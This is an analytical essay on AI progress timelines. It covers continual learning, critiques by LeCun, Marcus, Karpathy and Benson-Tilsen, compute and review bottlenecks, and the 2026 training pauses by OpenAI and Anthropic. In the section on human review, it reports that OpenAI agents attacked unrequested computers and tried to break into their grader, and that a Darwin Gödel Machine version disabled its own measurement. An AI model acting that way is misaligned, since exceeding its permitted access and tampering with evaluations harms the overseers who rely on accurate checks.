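Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that language models have a more basic limitation, which is that they don't get better at a job however much feedback they get. In his view, people are useful at work mainly because they do improve, as they learn what the boss likes, notice their own mistakes and pick up small tricks. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first wrong note and handing written instructions to the next, who has never played. He drew on about a hundred hours of trying to get models to do editing work for his podcast.

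A model that doesn't learn from corrections can take up much more of people's time, even if it starts out well. Suppose each job at first takes 30 minutes to correct. If the worker learns, so that this time halves every 20 jobs, correcting 200 jobs takes about 15 hours in total, compared with 100 hours if the worker never learns.

There are two good replies. One is that a model can use its context instead of changing its weights. Amodei argued in a 2026 interview with Patel that a model that reads a whole codebase into its context gets much of what a human programmer would have learned on the job. The other is that companies release new models every few months, so the system does learn, but slowly and for all customers at once.

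The first reply probably explains why AI has advanced faster in programming than in other office work. Code and much of its history are written down, but the reasons behind old code often are not. This may be part of why AI helped much less in the older repositories at He and colleagues' company. Results since 2025 also support the view that memory matters a great deal. For example, GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with the scaffold that managed its context. A sceptic can take this as proof that models are bad at remembering, while an optimist can take it as proof that ordinary software can fix the problem.

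Patel partly revised his view in December 2025, in *Thoughts on AI progress*. He expected companies to release something they would call continual learning within a year. He thought it would be real progress, but that learning on the job as well as a person does might take another five to ten years. AI companies were paying for large numbers of training exercises to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. Patel now also argued that if the models were close to learning like people, nobody would have to teach them each program in advance. In the self-distillation experiments, models retain several skills but not yet hundreds, which fits his forecast fairly well so far.

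Even if Patel is right, the lack of continual learning may not delay such systems for long. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system working to improve benchmark scores might discover learning methods that let a model update its weights during use. In that case, AI research would remove the obstacle for every other field. Patel himself expects very rapid progress once continual learning works, because many copies of a model could pool what they learn in different jobs.

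A fairly simple experiment would settle much of this. A company could keep one agent on the same old, poorly documented project for six months, then compare it with a fresh copy of the same model that gets only the written documentation. If the experienced agent needed far less correction, its memory would be good enough, whether or not its weights had changed.

### Whether language models lack something essential

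#### LeCun and compounding errors

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that systems based on language models will never rival human intelligence. As To Vima reports, he has compared their intelligence to a cat's. One of his best-known arguments is mathematical. A language model writes one token at a time, and if each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

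(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

The formula assumes that mistakes can never be repaired, but an agent can run its code, see that it fails and fix it. Agents could hardly have ported Bun to Rust without doing this. The evidence so far is against this part of LeCun's case, though it remains somewhat persuasive for work in which nothing reveals the mistake.

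LeCun argues more broadly that intelligence requires a model of the physical world and that text alone can't provide one. He may be right, but this matters less for programming than for robotics, because a system could write good payroll software with only a limited understanding of how objects fall.

#### Marcus and symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training, and that AI needs to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 count against the first claim, because GPT-6 Astra learned most of its games, which were new to the models. In September 2026 Marcus still denied that Astra was a general AI. The ARC-AGI-3 result doesn't contradict him on that, and the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim it does.

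On the second part, Marcus has a better case than his critics often allow. He points out that recent models improved partly because companies gave them tools such as code interpreters, which are the kind of symbolic software he had recommended. A coding agent that relies on compilers and tests is a hybrid of the sort he describes. But this is a dispute about what deserves credit for the improvement. If adding ordinary software to a language model is enough, then the missing part is cheap and already available, and automated programming need not be far away.

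#### Karpathy and the nines

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that general AI was about a decade away. He had found coding agents of little help in building a small language model from scratch, because his code was unusual and they kept trying to make it more conventional. But by January 2026, he was reporting that agents wrote about 80% of his code, up from about 20% two months earlier.

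Another of Karpathy's arguments has lasted better. From his years working on self-driving cars at Tesla, he concluded that each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. METR's success curve gives a similar result. With b = 1, a system that completes eight-hour tasks 99% of the time needs a 50% horizon of 99 × 8 hours, or about 790 hours. For 99.9%, it needs about 8,000 hours. Each further nine therefore takes about 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at four months per doubling. At that rate, the 50% horizon would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to 790 hours in early 2028. Nobody has checked that the curve holds so far from the middle, so these dates are very loose, but they suggest that banks, which need higher reliability, will have to wait years longer than researchers.

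#### Benson-Tilsen and the missing generator

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a LessWrong debate with Abram Demski, who took short timelines more seriously, that language models have absorbed the products of human thought without acquiring the process that created them. People need to understand a subject to pass a hard exam in it, so those who pass can usually develop new ideas in it too. A model that has read nearly everything may pass without that understanding, so its exam results are much weaker evidence that it can develop new ideas. He also asks why systems that know more than any person have contributed so few important new ideas.

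That question was strong in mid-2025 but is weaker now. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The company warns that the others may contain errors, but a model that only rearranged old proofs would be unlikely to produce so many new ones. Anthropic has also compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

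Benson-Tilsen's defenders can answer that proving a theorem is different from inventing the concepts that make a new field possible, and that mathematics has unusually clear rules for success. The two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test support them. But the objection has narrowed from "models can't produce anything new" to "models can't produce the most valuable kind of new things", and most commercial software doesn't require that kind.

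One could test whether models lack the learning process itself by designing a programming language around ideas found in no existing language and giving people and models the same short manual. If models needed hundreds of examples where a good programmer needed five, Benson-Tilsen would have a case that no one could rebut with benchmark scores. The test would be fairest if the models could also practise in the new language, since people learn that way too.

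### What else sets the pace

#### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of its products and the rest on experiments and other work. More or better researchers can't run more experiments unless they also get more chips.

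How much this matters depends on whether more research labour can replace chips. In a standard economic model, an input's share of spending indicates how much it contributes. By one estimate, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If the chips stay the same, research then grows with the cube root of labour, so ten times as much labour gives about 2.2 times as much research. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, calls it "very unlikely" that AI will make research 100 times faster within a few years once the time for experiments is included. Under the cube-root rule, a 100-fold speed-up would take a million times as much labour.

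The rule could be too pessimistic, because more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and a better researcher wastes fewer of them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the hypothesis that systems able to do all AI research would start a runaway loop, and names hardware as the sceptics' main objection. It could also be too optimistic. Some algorithmic improvements only pay off at large scale. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals

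min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Progress would then depend on building data centres, which takes years and often meets local opposition. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 alone because of it.

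The time each round takes is another limit. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that it depends crucially on how long each round takes. If a new model takes at least a month to train and test, there can be at most twelve rounds a year, however clever the system is. Each round could still bring a larger gain than the last, so progress could be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

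A company could learn a lot about this bottleneck by giving some teams more AI labour, others more chips and others both. If the extra labour achieved almost nothing without extra chips, hardware would be limiting the speed of progress.

#### People who check the work

Optimists expect AI to take over reviewing code too, as it has begun to do at He and colleagues' company. Trusting the AI is a harder problem. Amodei describes an incident in July 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine had similarly disabled its own measurement, though harmlessly and in a laboratory. Such incidents give companies a reason to review more of their agents' work just as the amount of that work grows.

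How long human review slows progress depends on whether it still catches faults that AI review misses. Companies can check this with their own data by comparing the rates of serious faults found, a year or two later, in changes that a person reviewed and in similar changes that only an AI reviewed. If the rates were the same, most human review would soon disappear, except where the law or a customer required it.

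#### Work that a machine can't score

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The self-improvement loop requires only the narrow kind, so AI could quickly get better at writing fast kernels and proving theorems while improving slowly at working out what a hospital needs from its booking system. They think this uneven acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

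The need for tests is probably the most important bottleneck for general-purpose automated programming. Much software comes with tests or can easily get them, but a description of what someone needs usually doesn't. Optimists expect skill gained on work with tests to carry over to work without them, as it did when Wei and colleagues' model practised on tests and then improved on problems described in English. But when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

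To test whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to writing software for ordinary customers, companies could ask customers with no programming knowledge to grade finished software without knowing who or what wrote it, and repeat this with each new model. If those grades rose about as fast as scores on checkable tasks, the skill would be carrying over. A widening gap would mean that AI companies can automate their own coding long before anyone can automate coding for everyone else.

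#### The pauses of 2026

AI companies also deliberately slowed their work in 2026. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It is unclear whether that pause has fully ended. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian-language article on Anthropic's delay, both companies continued to release advanced models and said they meant to slow the work, not stop it.

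In its latest delay, Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Its CEO, Amodei, announced this with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that this wait could get longer. For future legislation, Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

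A 14-day wait slows research only slightly at present, because researchers can keep using the old model. If the new model is three ECI points better and each point makes research 9% more productive, two weeks with the old model lose about three days' worth of work, and 90 days lose about three weeks' worth. But if the new model were ten points better and each point were worth 15%, the same waits would lose about 10 and 68 days' worth. The speed limit therefore slows research most when the feedback is strong, which is when Amodei wants it to.

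The pauses so far have moved dates by weeks or a few months, while forecasts such as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's differ by two years. Researchers can also plan experiments and improve their methods while a training run is on hold, and recover some of the lost time afterwards. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that companies might withhold new capabilities from the public but that research was unlikely to slow.

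A binding law would affect timing much more. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and some safety experts told Common Dreams that Amodei's proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. Unless governments act, one company's delay mostly gives its competitors time to catch up, so its effect depends on whether they wait too. If Anthropic starts training in January as planned and no other company has adopted a similar limit by then, the pauses of 2026 will have done very little to delay automated programming.
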